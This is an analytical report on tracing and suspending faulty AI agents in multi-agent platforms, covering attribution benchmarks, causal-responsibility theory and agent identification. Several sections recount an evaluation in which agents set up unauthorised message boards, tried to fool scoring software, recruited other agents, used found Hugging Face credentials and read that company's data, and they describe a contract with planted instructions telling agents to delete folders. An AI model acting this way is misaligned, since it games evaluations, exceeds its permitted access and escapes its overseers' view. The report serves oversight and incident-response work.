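Suppose that on 1 May 2026, Maria asks four of her agents to delete files whose contracts have ended. They delete 30 files, but 12 of those files have contracts that are still running.

| Step | Agent | What it did | Result if someone had corrected this step |
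|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked the indexer to list the files and the checker to mark those with expired contracts | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Indexer | Listed 40 files, one of them twice | Failure: the 12 files are still lost |
| 3 | Checker | Read the end date 04/07/2026 as 7 April instead of 4 July, and wrongly marked 12 files | Success |
| 4 | Planner | Sent the checker's list to the cleaner | Success, if the planner had noticed the dates |
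| 5 | Cleaner | Deleted the 30 marked files | Success, if the cleaner had refused to delete the 12 |
| 6 | Cleaner | Reported that the job was complete | Failure: the files are already gone |

Correcting step 3, 4 or 5 would have saved the files. Step 3 is the earliest, so the misread date is the decisive error and the checker is at fault. The indexer also made a mistake, but that mistake did no harm.

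An identifier on the delete command would be enough to find the cleaner and stop the deletions. Failure attribution is useful for finding the checker, which would misread the next list of dates too.

Which agent is at fault also depends on how the decisive step is defined. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If the planner's job included checking the dates, the team could still have recovered after step 3, so the decisive step would be step 4 and the planner would be at fault. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for failures that no single correction would have prevented, which is to choose the step whose correction would have helped most. In such cases, it may be fairer to say that several agents share the blame.

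### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues created the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 logs of failed jobs from 127 multi-agent systems. The jobs are mostly questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. In 126 of the logs, software called CaptainAgent assembled the team automatically, and these logs average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and average about 52 steps. Experts marked the agent at fault and the decisive step in each log, and settled difficult cases over several rounds of discussion.

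Zhang and colleagues tried three simple ways of using a language model to find the agent and step at fault. All-at-Once has the model read the whole log and name an agent and a step. Step-by-Step has it go through the log in order and decide at each step whether the decisive error has occurred. Binary Search has it repeatedly decide which half of the remaining log contains the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the exact step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

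A platform can suspend the agent at fault once it knows which agent that is, but to repair the damage it also needs to know the step where the error occurred. If the platform knows that the checker first misread a date at step 3, it can restore every file that the checker marked from then on. Without knowing the step, it may have to review everything the checker has ever done.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have basic difficulties in finding errors and reasoning about them in long records of interactions among many agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, cites the benchmark as strong evidence for keeping people involved in attributing failures.

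### What fuller logs add

The Who&When logs record each agent's outputs but not everything it read. In the example of Maria's files, such a log might show that the checker marked 12 files but not which dates it saw. An investigator couldn't tell whether the checker had misread the dates or the indexer had supplied the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the fault from the outputs alone.

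The TraceElephant benchmark measures how much difference this makes. It contains 220 failures from 380 runs of CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a single agent that repairs software, so the benchmark treats parts of it, such as the planning module, as separate agents. The logs record each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, its instructions and the design of the system. A language model with tools for searching the log then looked for the fault.

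With the full log, the model identified the right agent in about 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs, accuracy fell to 56% and 19%. When the information about instructions and design was also removed, it fell to 54% and 17%, close to the original Who&When results. The drop without inputs supports recording what an agent reads, even though it takes up a lot of space.

Chen and colleagues also let the model re-run the system from a suspicious step to test whether a correction changed the outcome. This raised accuracy in finding the step to 33%, but accuracy in finding the agent rose only from 65.9% to 66.7%. Re-running the system matches the definition of a decisive error more closely than asking a model to imagine what would have happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that some kinds of attribution require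 re-running. But a platform can't safely re-run a job that deletes files or pays out money unless it has a copy of the system to run it on.

These figures are for a model that knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the model named the right agent in 59% of cases and the right step in 26%. When it could re-run the system, those rates were 61% and 28%. A platform investigating lost files may fall between these two cases, because it knows that the 12 files should still exist but may not know what a correct list would have contained.

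Early errors were much harder to find in Magentic-One's logs. The model found the decisive step 8% of the time when it was in the first third of the log, 19% when it was in the middle third, and 52% when it was in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until later work fails. This is a problem for a platform because an early error has the most time to spread to other agents.

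### Do experts agree on the answer?

An accuracy score is only as reliable as the expert answers it is measured against. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, doubt that most failures have one correct answer. They collected 289 logs for a benchmark called MP-Bench and asked three experts to independently mark every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

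One reason is that experts disagree about how the agents should have done the job. If an agent searches the web for a figure that it could have calculated, one expert may see a mistake and another a reasonable choice. MP-Bench therefore ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, and scores a model on how closely its ranking matches the experts' ranking. Models do far better than chance on this measure. On the shorter logs, the best model scored about 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. On the longer logs, the best score was 0.44, compared with 0.13.

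The authors conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at this task than they are. That may be true for developers, who can use a ranked list of things to fix. But a platform deciding which agent to suspend needs to know how often the top-ranked agent is the one at fault, and a good ranking score doesn't show that.

Experts disagree less about which agent was at fault than about which step, because two experts may mark different steps by the same agent. For TraceElephant, annotators had to choose one agent and one step, and they agreed more. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, a method that always matched the experts' final answer would sometimes name an agent that another careful expert would not have blamed.

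### How two of the strongest methods work

Later methods do much better than the three that Zhang and colleagues tried, mainly because they work out how information moved between the agents before they look for the fault. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, has five stages:

1. A language model works out from the original request what a successful result would look like. It then finds the step near the end of the log where the failure became visible. In Maria's case, this might be the cleaner's report that it had deleted 30 files.
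2. The model divides the log into subtasks and links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. The cleaner's deletions link back to the planner's message, which links back to the checker's list.
3. Starting from the visible failure, the method follows these links backwards and collects every step that contributed. The model then goes through the collected steps in order and notes where an error was introduced, passed on, changed or corrected. It separately looks for loops, in which agents keep trying the same thing without making progress.
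4. The model picks at most two suspects from the chain of errors and two from the loops.
5. For each suspect, the model judges whether a small repair to that step would have prevented the failure. If several repairs would have worked, it applies rules about responsibility, such as distinguishing an agent that wrote a bad plan from one that only carried it out.

In the example, the checker introduced the error, and the planner and cleaner passed it on, so EMFA should choose step 3. Following the chain of errors is the most important part of the method. When Liao and colleagues left this out and used only the loops, accuracy in identifying the exact step on the Magentic-One logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. No stage re-runs the agents, so the final judgement is a model's opinion about what would have happened.

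Wang and colleagues use a more mathematical test in their method, DCFA:

1. A language model lists every step that looks wrong, including small mistakes.
2. It draws a graph of which steps led to which. It links one step to a later one only if it judges that the later step wouldn't have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
3. It uses the graph to make a first guess at the decisive error.
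4. It writes a corrected version of the whole log. For each step *i*, it then combines the corrected steps up to *i* with the original steps after *i*, and predicts the outcome. S(*i*) measures how similar this outcome is to the correct one. The benefit of correcting step *i* is

   ΔS(*i*) = S(*i*) − S(*i* − 1)

5. Starting from the first guess, the method moves along the graph in both directions. Each time, it goes to the neighbouring step with the greatest benefit, and it stops when no neighbour has a positive one. The model chooses the decisive error from the steps on this short list.

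Suppose the method's first guess is step 4, where Maria's planner forwarded the list. The predicted outcome's similarity is 0.5 when only steps 1 and 2 are corrected, 0.9 when step 3 is corrected too, and still 0.9 when step 4 is also corrected. The benefit is 0.4 for step 3 and zero for step 4, so the search moves back to step 3 and the checker.

Wang and colleagues give a real case from Who&When, in which three agents had to find the missing character in a short computer program. At step 8, one agent returned incomplete information about the programming language. At step 9, a second agent passed it on without checking, and at step 12 a third made up a solution. DCFA identified step 12 as the fault because correcting it would have helped most. Correcting either earlier step would have reduced the problem but not solved it.

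The DCFA test requires the correct answer to the original task. It takes about 300 seconds per log, compared with 32 seconds if the method stops at its first guess. The extra time raises average accuracy at finding the step at fault from about 30% to 33%.

### Current scores

The table compares methods that were run on the Who&When logs without access to the correct answer. Each cell gives the percentage of logs for which the method named the right agent, followed by the percentage for which it named the right step. Where a method has scores for both groups of logs, the last column gives their average, weighted by the number of logs in each group.

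| Method | 58 longer logs (Magentic-One) | 126 shorter logs (CaptainAgent) | All 184 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 / 4.2 | 29.1 / 19.1 | 23.7 / 14.4 |
| Step-by-Step | 34.3 / 6.9 | 28.3 / 17.8 | 30.2 / 14.4 |
| All-at-Once | 48.3 / 5.2 | 59.5 / 15.9 | 56.0 / 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | 58.7 / 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon | – | – | 67.4 / 43.5 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 / 29.3 | 68.8 / 45.6 | 69.9 / 40.5 |
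| EMFA | 74.1 / 32.8 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 69.0 / 44.6 |

The two DeepSeek rows come from *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), and the others from Liao and colleagues. CHIEF is an earlier method that also builds a graph of causes. The table omits DCFA because that method had access to the correct answers. With them, DCFA found the right step in up to 53.2% of the shorter logs and 24.1% of the longer ones, depending on the language model.

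The best methods name the right agent about 70% of the time and the right step about 45% of the time. The differences between them are small. CHIEF names the right agent in about two more logs out of 184 than EMFA does, and EMFA finds the right step in about two more of the longer logs than CHIEF does. EMFA's main results use GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and EMFA did worse with each of the three newer models that Liao and colleagues tried. That may be because they had designed its instructions around GPT-4o, so newer models might still raise these scores.

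Jiang and colleagues trained ASCon, a small model, on 3,208 logs with known faults. It combines what happened before and after each step with the role and past behaviour of the agent that took it. On 790 new logs from the same collection, it identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time. On Who&When, without further training, those figures were only 45.7% and 20.1%. ASCon was more useful as an aid to another model, almost doubling DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy in finding the step when its output was supplied along with the log.

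A platform that runs the same kinds of agents every day could train a model like this on its own past failures and might get closer to the higher figures. However, software generated the labels in ASCon's training collection, partly by inserting faults. Inserted faults may be easier to recognise than natural ones, and In and colleagues question how reliable such automatic labels are.

### Reading a log is not the same as identifying its authors

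All of these benchmarks label each step with the agent that took it, so they test whether a method can work out which named agent caused the failure, but not whether it can identify unknown agents. Much of the work in the Hugging Face investigation went into identifying the agents, and a method like EMFA would have been little help with messages whose senders were unknown.

The teams in the benchmarks are also small, and one agent acts at a time. A random guess is right for 29% of the shorter Who&When logs, but it would be right only 0.1% of the time among the file-storage customer's 1,000 agents. The longest Magentic-One logs have 130 steps, whereas many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens. Scores of around 70% may therefore not carry over to a large platform. They would be more relevant if the platform could first use identifiers and task numbers to narrow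 the search to the few agents that worked on one job.

The agents in the benchmarks were trying to complete their tasks and failed. They had no reason to mislead an investigator, unlike the agents that put false results into their transcripts during OpenAI's evaluation. A method that traces errors through a log could identify the wrong agent if some of the entries are false.

Finally, the benchmarks start after the job has failed, so a fault is known to exist and there is time to look for it. A harmful agent would keep running for about five minutes while DCFA processed the log. The human experts in MP-Bench were slower, needing about 31 minutes for each of the longer logs.

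*EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for faults while the agents are still working. As soon as an agent finishes a step, the system compares the agent's reasoning with a library of past failures. If it finds a close match, it tells the agent to reconsider. This approach relies on failures recurring. In each of three systems that the paper examines, every failure fell into one of just three types. Checks took about five seconds, and F1 scores for diagnosing the failure ranged from 63% to 79%. F1 combines missed faults and false alarms, so these scores aren't comparable with the accuracies in the table. The paper describes its results as preliminary. The system would also have trouble with a kind of failure that wasn't in its library, and OpenAI's first message board was probably a failure of that sort.

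### What the scores would mean for suspensions

Suppose each incident has one source, and a platform suspends the one agent the method names, which is the source with probability *p*. In 100 incidents, the platform can expect to suspend the right agent 100*p* times. In the other 100(1 − *p*) incidents, it suspends an innocent agent and leaves the source running.

| Basis for *p* | *p* | Right agent suspended | Innocent agent suspended and source missed |
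|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess, Who&When | 23.7% | 23.7 | 76.3 |
| ASCon alone, on unfamiliar logs | 45.7% | 45.7 | 54.3 |
| Best original method, Who&When | 53.5% | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| Full logs and the correct answer, TraceElephant | 65.9% | 65.9 | 34.1 |
| CHIEF, all Who&When logs | 69.9% | 69.9 | 30.1 |
| EMFA, longer Who&When logs | 74.1% | 74.1 | 25.9 |
| ASCon, on familiar kinds of logs | 81.0% | 81.0 | 19.0 |

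The rows come from different sets of logs, so they show a range of possibilities, not a ranking. At CHIEF's accuracy, the platform would suspend about 30 innocent agents and miss about 30 sources in 100 incidents.

A platform could instead suspend the whole team. With four agents per team, this would stop all 100 sources but also suspend 300 innocent agents. Naming one agent spares about 270 of them but leaves 30 sources running. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed source can do, which also determines how sure a platform should be before it acts on a suspicion. A platform might accept the missed sources if the agents are sorting holiday photos, but it would probably do better to pause all four if they are making payments.

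These figures hold only if the platform knows who wrote each log entry. OpenAI's second search in the Hugging Face case traced only 40% of the sampled messages about the attack. If a platform could identify who wrote the entries in only 40 of 100 incidents, and CHIEF's accuracy applied to those, it would suspend the right agent in 28 incidents and an innocent one in 12. It would have nobody to suspend in the other 60, so it would miss 72 sources. If it could identify the writers in 99 incidents, matching the 99% that the investigators eventually reached, it would suspend the right agent in about 69 and miss about 31 sources. Even a perfect method for reading the logs would find at most 40 sources if only 40 incidents were traceable, so better identifiers would prevent more misses.

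If a platform suspends Maria's indexer and the deletions continue, it knows to look further. But if it suspends the cleaner, the deletions stop, and the platform may wrongly conclude that it has found the agent at fault. Wang and colleagues recommend using their method to assist human analysis, not replace it. Here, a person could keep the cleaner suspended while checking where its list of files came from.

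## What if no single agent is at fault?

Maria's cleaner agent deleted 12 files by mistake because her checker agent had misread a date. The platform could have fixed that problem by suspending the checker. In other incidents, the cause is a document, tool or model that many agents use. Even if a perfect log identified the agent that did the harm, suspending that agent would leave the cause in place.

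### Instructions planted in an input

Suppose the file-storage customer's agents also file documents that arrive from outside. An attacker sends a contract with hidden instructions for any agent reading it to delete the folder it is working in. Agent 0417 opens the contract and deletes a folder, and the platform suspends 0417 within a minute. The contract then returns to the queue, where another agent opens it and deletes a second folder. The platform can keep losing folders this way even if it identifies the right agent each time.

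The smallest useful response is to remove the contract. The platform should also search its logs for other agents that have read it, since they may be about to act on it or may have copied its text into notes that other agents use. If 0417 and two others have read the contract, the platform can pause those three and leave the other 997 working. It can later restart the three from a point before they read it.

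Removing one contract doesn't stop the attacker from sending another. If the agents obey hidden text in any document, all 1,000 share the weakness, and the platform may have to stop them from opening outside documents until someone fixes it. They could still work on the files they already have.

Harmful instructions can also come from other agents. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation started with instructions to solve each task using only one specific weakness. They also received requests and assignments on the message board, and Wijk and colleagues think they may have treated these as instructions too. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain this, but the investigation didn't test that explanation. Some long-running agents looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin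 those agents' own tasks.

If OpenAI had suspended an agent that ran such an experiment, the recruiter could have found another. Closing the board would have cut off both the recruiter and its recruits. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the package service, so closing it would have had a large effect at first. But agents had already used a different part of the service for an earlier board, and could have gone back to that part. On 20 July, OpenAI removed the whole package service from the agents' research environment.

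### Defects that many agents share

A common-cause fault is one that many agents have because they share a model, an instruction, a tool or an input. Suppose an update makes the agents' date-reading tool swap the day and the month. The update reaches 50 of the platform's 1,000 agents, and 40 of those encounter dates that the tool misreads. Each of the 40 marks 12 current contracts as expired, and the platform loses those files before it suspends the agent. In total, the platform correctly suspends 40 agents but loses 480 files. It may lose more if it replaces the suspended agents with fresh copies, because the copies use the same tool.

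Withdrawing the updated tool would have prevented most of this. The 50 agents could return to the previous version or do work that doesn't involve dates, and the other 950 would be unaffected.

A faulty model version usually affects more agents. If all 1,000 agents run on it and the fault is dangerous, the smallest useful response is to stop all 1,000, even if the platform has a perfect identifier and a complete log for every agent. Better identification can narrow a response no further than the agents that share the fault.

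The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack seems to have had a fault of this kind. OpenAI reviewed the model's training records and found rare cases in which agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels. OpenAI believes the agents were extending what they had learned from an official collaboration tool. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

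Different agents on the message board also seem to have had the same ideas independently. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own, and Wijk and colleagues believe it wasn't copying the first. Removing the first agent would therefore probably not have kept mailboxes off the board.

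### Harm from many harmless acts

Suppose a customer complains to the online shop 30 times about the same late parcel, and each of the shop's 30 refund agents grants a €20 goodwill payment, as its instructions allow. The shop loses €600, although every log entry is correct. Comparing what each agent received with what it did exposed the error in the €480 refund, but it would not reveal a problem here. The harm appears only when someone adds up the payments to that customer. The shop can then hold any further payments to the customer and keep all its agents working.

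If the customer had complained to 30 different shops, each shop would have seen one ordinary payment. Reid and colleagues warn of failures like this, which arise when agents interact and which no single organisation's controls can address.

OpenAI's package service failed under heavy activity on 4 July, and OpenAI doesn't single out any agent as the cause. This is only a partial example of harm without a single agent at fault, because not all of the agents' acts were harmless individually. Agents with administrator access were already running their own commands on the service.

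### Why the usual test of causation fails

An act usually counts as a cause of some harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The definition of a decisive error in failure attribution relies on the same counterfactual test. The test works for the €480 refund, because the shop would have lost nothing if agent S-4 had passed on the right amount. It fails under redundancy, when more agents contribute to the harm than are needed to produce it.

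Suppose a service fails when it receives more than 10,000 requests a minute, and 200 agents each send it 60. The total is 12,000, so the service fails. If any one agent were removed, the total would be 11,940 and the service would still fail, so none of the 200 agents caused the failure according to the counterfactual test.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by allowing other changes before applying the test. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had some of the other facts been different. They then measure how far the act was from being decisive:

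degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act becomes decisive. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters, in which Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0. If one voter had switched, Mr. B would still have won 10–1, so no single vote was decisive. If five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have changed the winner. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. If Mr. B had won 6–5, *k* would be 0 and each of his six voters would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

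The degrees don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are no use for dividing a fine among the people responsible.

They are more useful for predicting whether a suspension will work. In the example of the overloaded service, stopping 33 agents would leave 167 sending 10,020 requests a minute. Stopping one more would bring the total to 9,960 and save the service. Each agent therefore has a *k* of 33 and a degree of responsibility of 1/34, and the platform must stop 34 agents to prevent the failure. It could instead limit each of the 200 agents to 45 requests a minute, for a total of 9,000.

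Chockler and Halpern suggest using degree of responsibility to assess fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep working when parts of it fail. If three components can each produce a result, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the system can lose any two of them and still produce it. Engineers want this redundancy in a power network, but it is a problem for a platform when the components are agents and the result is an attack.

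### Uncertainty is different from redundancy

Responsibility can also seem shared because nobody knows who caused the harm. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one of them has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew before acting.

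A platform is in a similar position if ten agents share a key and one of them deletes a file. As far as the platform can tell, each agent has a one in ten chance of being the source. A reliable identifier would show which agent did it, and that agent would have a degree of responsibility of 1 while the other nine had 0. In the 11–0 election, each voter's responsibility is 1/6 even if everyone knows how each person voted. Better identifiers therefore reduce the platform's uncertainty, but responsibility is still divided when more agents contributed to a harm than were needed to cause it.

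### Would removing one coordinating agent have stopped the attack?

One agent in the Hugging Face incident looks like an obvious target for suspension. It joined the main message board about ten hours after the board began, with the same task as the agent that had started the board but a much larger remaining budget. It took over the first agent's notes and organised projects involving hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents they examined, nine had at some point received assignments from it, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

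Most of the organiser's assignments, however, concerned ways to fool the test's scoring software. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work, but the organiser was not one of the attack's main coordinators. The agent that had started the board prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, and a different agent found some. On 11 July the same agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and another agent confirmed that it worked. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The organiser sent some assignments related to the attack, but only once it was under way. By then the organiser's share of all assignments had fallen from about 20% on 9 July to about 5%.

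Removing the organiser on 9 July might have slowed the projects that led to the attack, but by 11 July it would probably have made little difference, because many agents were already pursuing the attack and others were coordinating them.

The organiser's degree of responsibility depends on what would have happened without it. The organiser was not among the attack's 11 main coordinators. If the attack needed one coordinator, and either the organiser or any of those 11 could have filled the role, *k* is 11 and the organiser's degree of responsibility is 1/12. If the attack needed all 12 agents, the degree is 1. If the attack would have happened without any coordinator, the degree is 0.

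The records don't show which of these is closest to the truth. Activity did fall after the 11 coordinators stopped, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, so the two effects can't be separated. The attack may also have become less attractive because it had turned up little that would help to fool the scoring software. On 13 July, another agent seems to have coordinated what remained of the attack. That suggests coordinators were replaceable, although Wijk and colleagues are less confident about this agent's part in the attack than about its other work.

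The assignment figures also have weaknesses. The 10% comes from comparing two different ways of classifying messages, and Wijk and colleagues call it uncertain. An agent that received an assignment may not have carried it out, or may have done the same thing without it. Re-running the evaluation many times with and without the organiser would be a better test, but the investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

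Even with such a test, the degree of responsibility would not fully show which agents to stop first, because it ignores how much each one did. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the larger voter can split its votes, the smaller one has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change, splitting the 1,000 votes evenly, would make its vote decisive. By the same logic, an agent that did one task could score as highly as one that directed hundreds of others.

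### Finding what the affected agents have in common

Identifiers and logs are still needed when the right response is to remove a document or withdraw a tool. To find that document or tool, the platform has to compare the agents that caused harm with those that didn't. It can do that only if it can tell the agents apart and knows what each one was using.

In the example of the faulty date tool, the logs might show the following.

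| Factor recorded in the logs | 40 affected agents | 960 unaffected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on the current model version | 40 (100%) | 960 (100%) |
| Works on supplier contracts | 22 (55%) | 528 (55%) |
| Works for Maria | 16 (40%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Uses the updated date tool | 40 (100%) | 10 (1%) |

The kind of contract makes no difference, since it is equally common in both groups. The updated tool explains the pattern better than Maria does, even though 16 of her 20 agents are affected. All 20 use the tool, and their 80% rate matches that of the 30 other agents that use it (24 out of 30). None of the agents without the tool are affected. If the platform restricted Maria, it would stop 16 of the affected agents and leave 24 marking the wrong files.

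*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) uses a comparison of this kind, called spectrum analysis, to find the action responsible for a failed job. It builds a table with a row for each run and a column for each combination of an agent, an action and a state. Each cell records whether the combination occurred in that run, and a separate list records which runs succeeded. The method uses this data to give each combination a suspiciousness score. A platform could build a similar table with a row for each agent and a column for each tool, document and model version.

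The method can work with only a few incidents when the common factor is rare. Only 5% of the 1,000 agents use the updated tool, so the chance that three agents picked at random would all use it is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. Three incidents would therefore be enough to strongly suspect the tool. If half the agents used it, three random agents would all use it one time in eight, and the platform would need more incidents. It would also need more if it were comparing thousands of factors, since a few would match by coincidence.

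In OpenAI's investigation, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were unsolved, but they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. These findings suggest narrower responses than stopping the whole evaluation, such as withdrawing the unsolved tasks or shortening the time allowed for reasoning. Either response would have had a drawback, because OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, and some of the unsolved tasks may have been very hard but possible.

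The comparison requires logs from agents that did nothing wrong. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct in great detail what the agents on the board did, but they analyzed only agents that had used the board. That suited their questions about the attack, but it left them no unaffected agents to compare with the affected ones to see what made them different. A platform that deletes the logs of every agent nobody has complained about would have the same problem.

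The comparison also can't reveal the effect of a factor that every agent shares. In the table, all 1,000 agents run the current model version, so there is no way to tell whether the tool would have caused the same errors with a different model. The platform could find out by running some agents on the previous version. If it introduces new versions gradually, it will already have agents on both versions when something goes wrong.

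## What if the identifier is false, stolen or missing?

A platform can compare its agents only if it logs each action under the agent that took it. Suppose an attacker steals the credential of agent 0417, one of the file-storage customer's 1,000 agents, and deletes files with it. The storage platform logs the deletions under 0417. If the platform shuts down 0417 but leaves the credential valid, it stops an innocent agent and the deletions continue. If it revokes the credential, the deletions stop, and 0417 can go back to work with a new one.

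The table lists five ways an identifier can mislead a platform, with the likely result if the platform acts on what its records show.

| Problem | Whom the records name | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a credential | Its rightful holder | Wrong local response: an innocent agent or user loses access |
| An agent works under its user's login | The user | Forced wider response: the person loses access along with the agent |
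| An agent chooses its own name | Whoever the agent claims to be | Ineffective if the agent changes its name, wrong if the name belongs to someone else |
| A blocked user opens a new account | An apparently new user | Ineffective response |
| Someone runs an agent privately, with no identifier | Nobody | Forced wider response against all similar traffic |

Stolen credentials can also mislead an investigation. OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face credentials during the July attack, and an investigator who trusted the names on them might have looked for the culprit inside Hugging Face. One warning sign is a mismatch between the storage platform's log and 0417's own log, like the extra email in Zhao's mail gateway example.

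### Agents that use a person's login

The assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, can log in to a user's shopping accounts and place orders, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the assistant runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser. A browser normally identifies itself to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would show Amazon when the assistant was active.

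If the assistant ordered 50 kettles instead of five, Amazon's records would show a customer ordering 50 kettles. Amazon could cancel the order, but suspending the account to prevent more mistakes would lock out the customer too.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. On 4 August a federal appeals court overturned the ban. It concluded that, on the evidence so far, the users rather than Perplexity were accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September. The ruling concerns an early stage of one case and doesn't give AI agents general immunity. For now, the court has attributed the visits to the users, who are also the ones identified in Amazon's records.

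### Names that agents choose for themselves

A program can put any name in its user-agent string. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check which names AI chatbots' web-reading programs actually use. The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visiting program different details. One program might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about these people and companies. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", its information had probably come from the second program.

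The method worked for 18 of the chatbots. Six of them returned information collected by a program that identified itself as an ordinary browser, such as Chrome. Information from one, Kimi, matched visits under nine different names, and Seiden and colleagues infer that it rotates through a long list. A website would probably achieve little by blocking one of these names, and blocking Chrome would turn away a large share of its human visitors.

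Seiden and colleagues also found that the answers of 10 chatbots contained information collected by search engines' programs. A website might have to disappear from the search engine altogether to keep its pages out of those answers. Although these programs mostly fetch pages, and an agent may also fill in forms and place orders, both send websites the same kind of self-chosen name.

### Blocked users who return

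When a blocked user opens a new account, the platform's records are accurate but don't connect the new account to the old one. OpenAI asks its business customers to stop blocked users from coming back, so each customer has to find its own way to recognise them.

A platform that can't recognise returning users can limit every new account instead. For example, the storage platform might let new accounts delete only 100 files a day during their first week. This would slow a returning attacker, but it would also inconvenience every honest newcomer.

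### How many agents identify themselves?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only seven had both a published, stable user-agent string and published internet addresses, which a website needs to check that a visitor is what it claims to be. Six used strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic looked much like a person's. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

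These figures describe what companies say about their agents, since Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents' behaviour. Some agents may identify themselves even if their developers haven't documented it, and others may not always use their published names. Perplexity publishes names for two of its programs, but Cloudflare has documented other Perplexity programs that used generic names to get around websites' blocks. The index also leaves out the many agents that people build for themselves.

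### Signed requests

Websites can use cryptography to check a signature, but not a name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, the scheme behind ChatGPT Agent's signatures. The agent's operator creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key in a directory on the web. Each request includes a signature and can include the directory's address. The website fetches the public key and uses it to confirm that whoever holds the secret key signed the request.

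An earlier draft, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), requires the signature to cover the website's name or the page's full address, and the times the signature was created and expires. A signature copied from a visit to one shop would therefore fail at another and soon stop working at the first. But a thief who had the secret key could still sign anything in the operator's name.

The scheme is spreading, but Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* still describes it as niche on the open web. The directory reports that OpenAI signs its agents' requests, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore does so by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. The IETF working group adopted its first draft only in September 2026. According to Singh (2026), the existing drafts assumed that each operator hosts its own key directory, although individuals run a large and growing number of agents.

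A signature may also be less specific than a platform needs. If ChatGPT Agent sends a shop a fraudulent order, the signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's service, but not necessarily which user or agent instance was responsible. The shop could block every ChatGPT Agent user, or, because it knows the request came from OpenAI, it could send OpenAI the details and ask it to find the instance.

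### Tracing an unidentified agent to its owner

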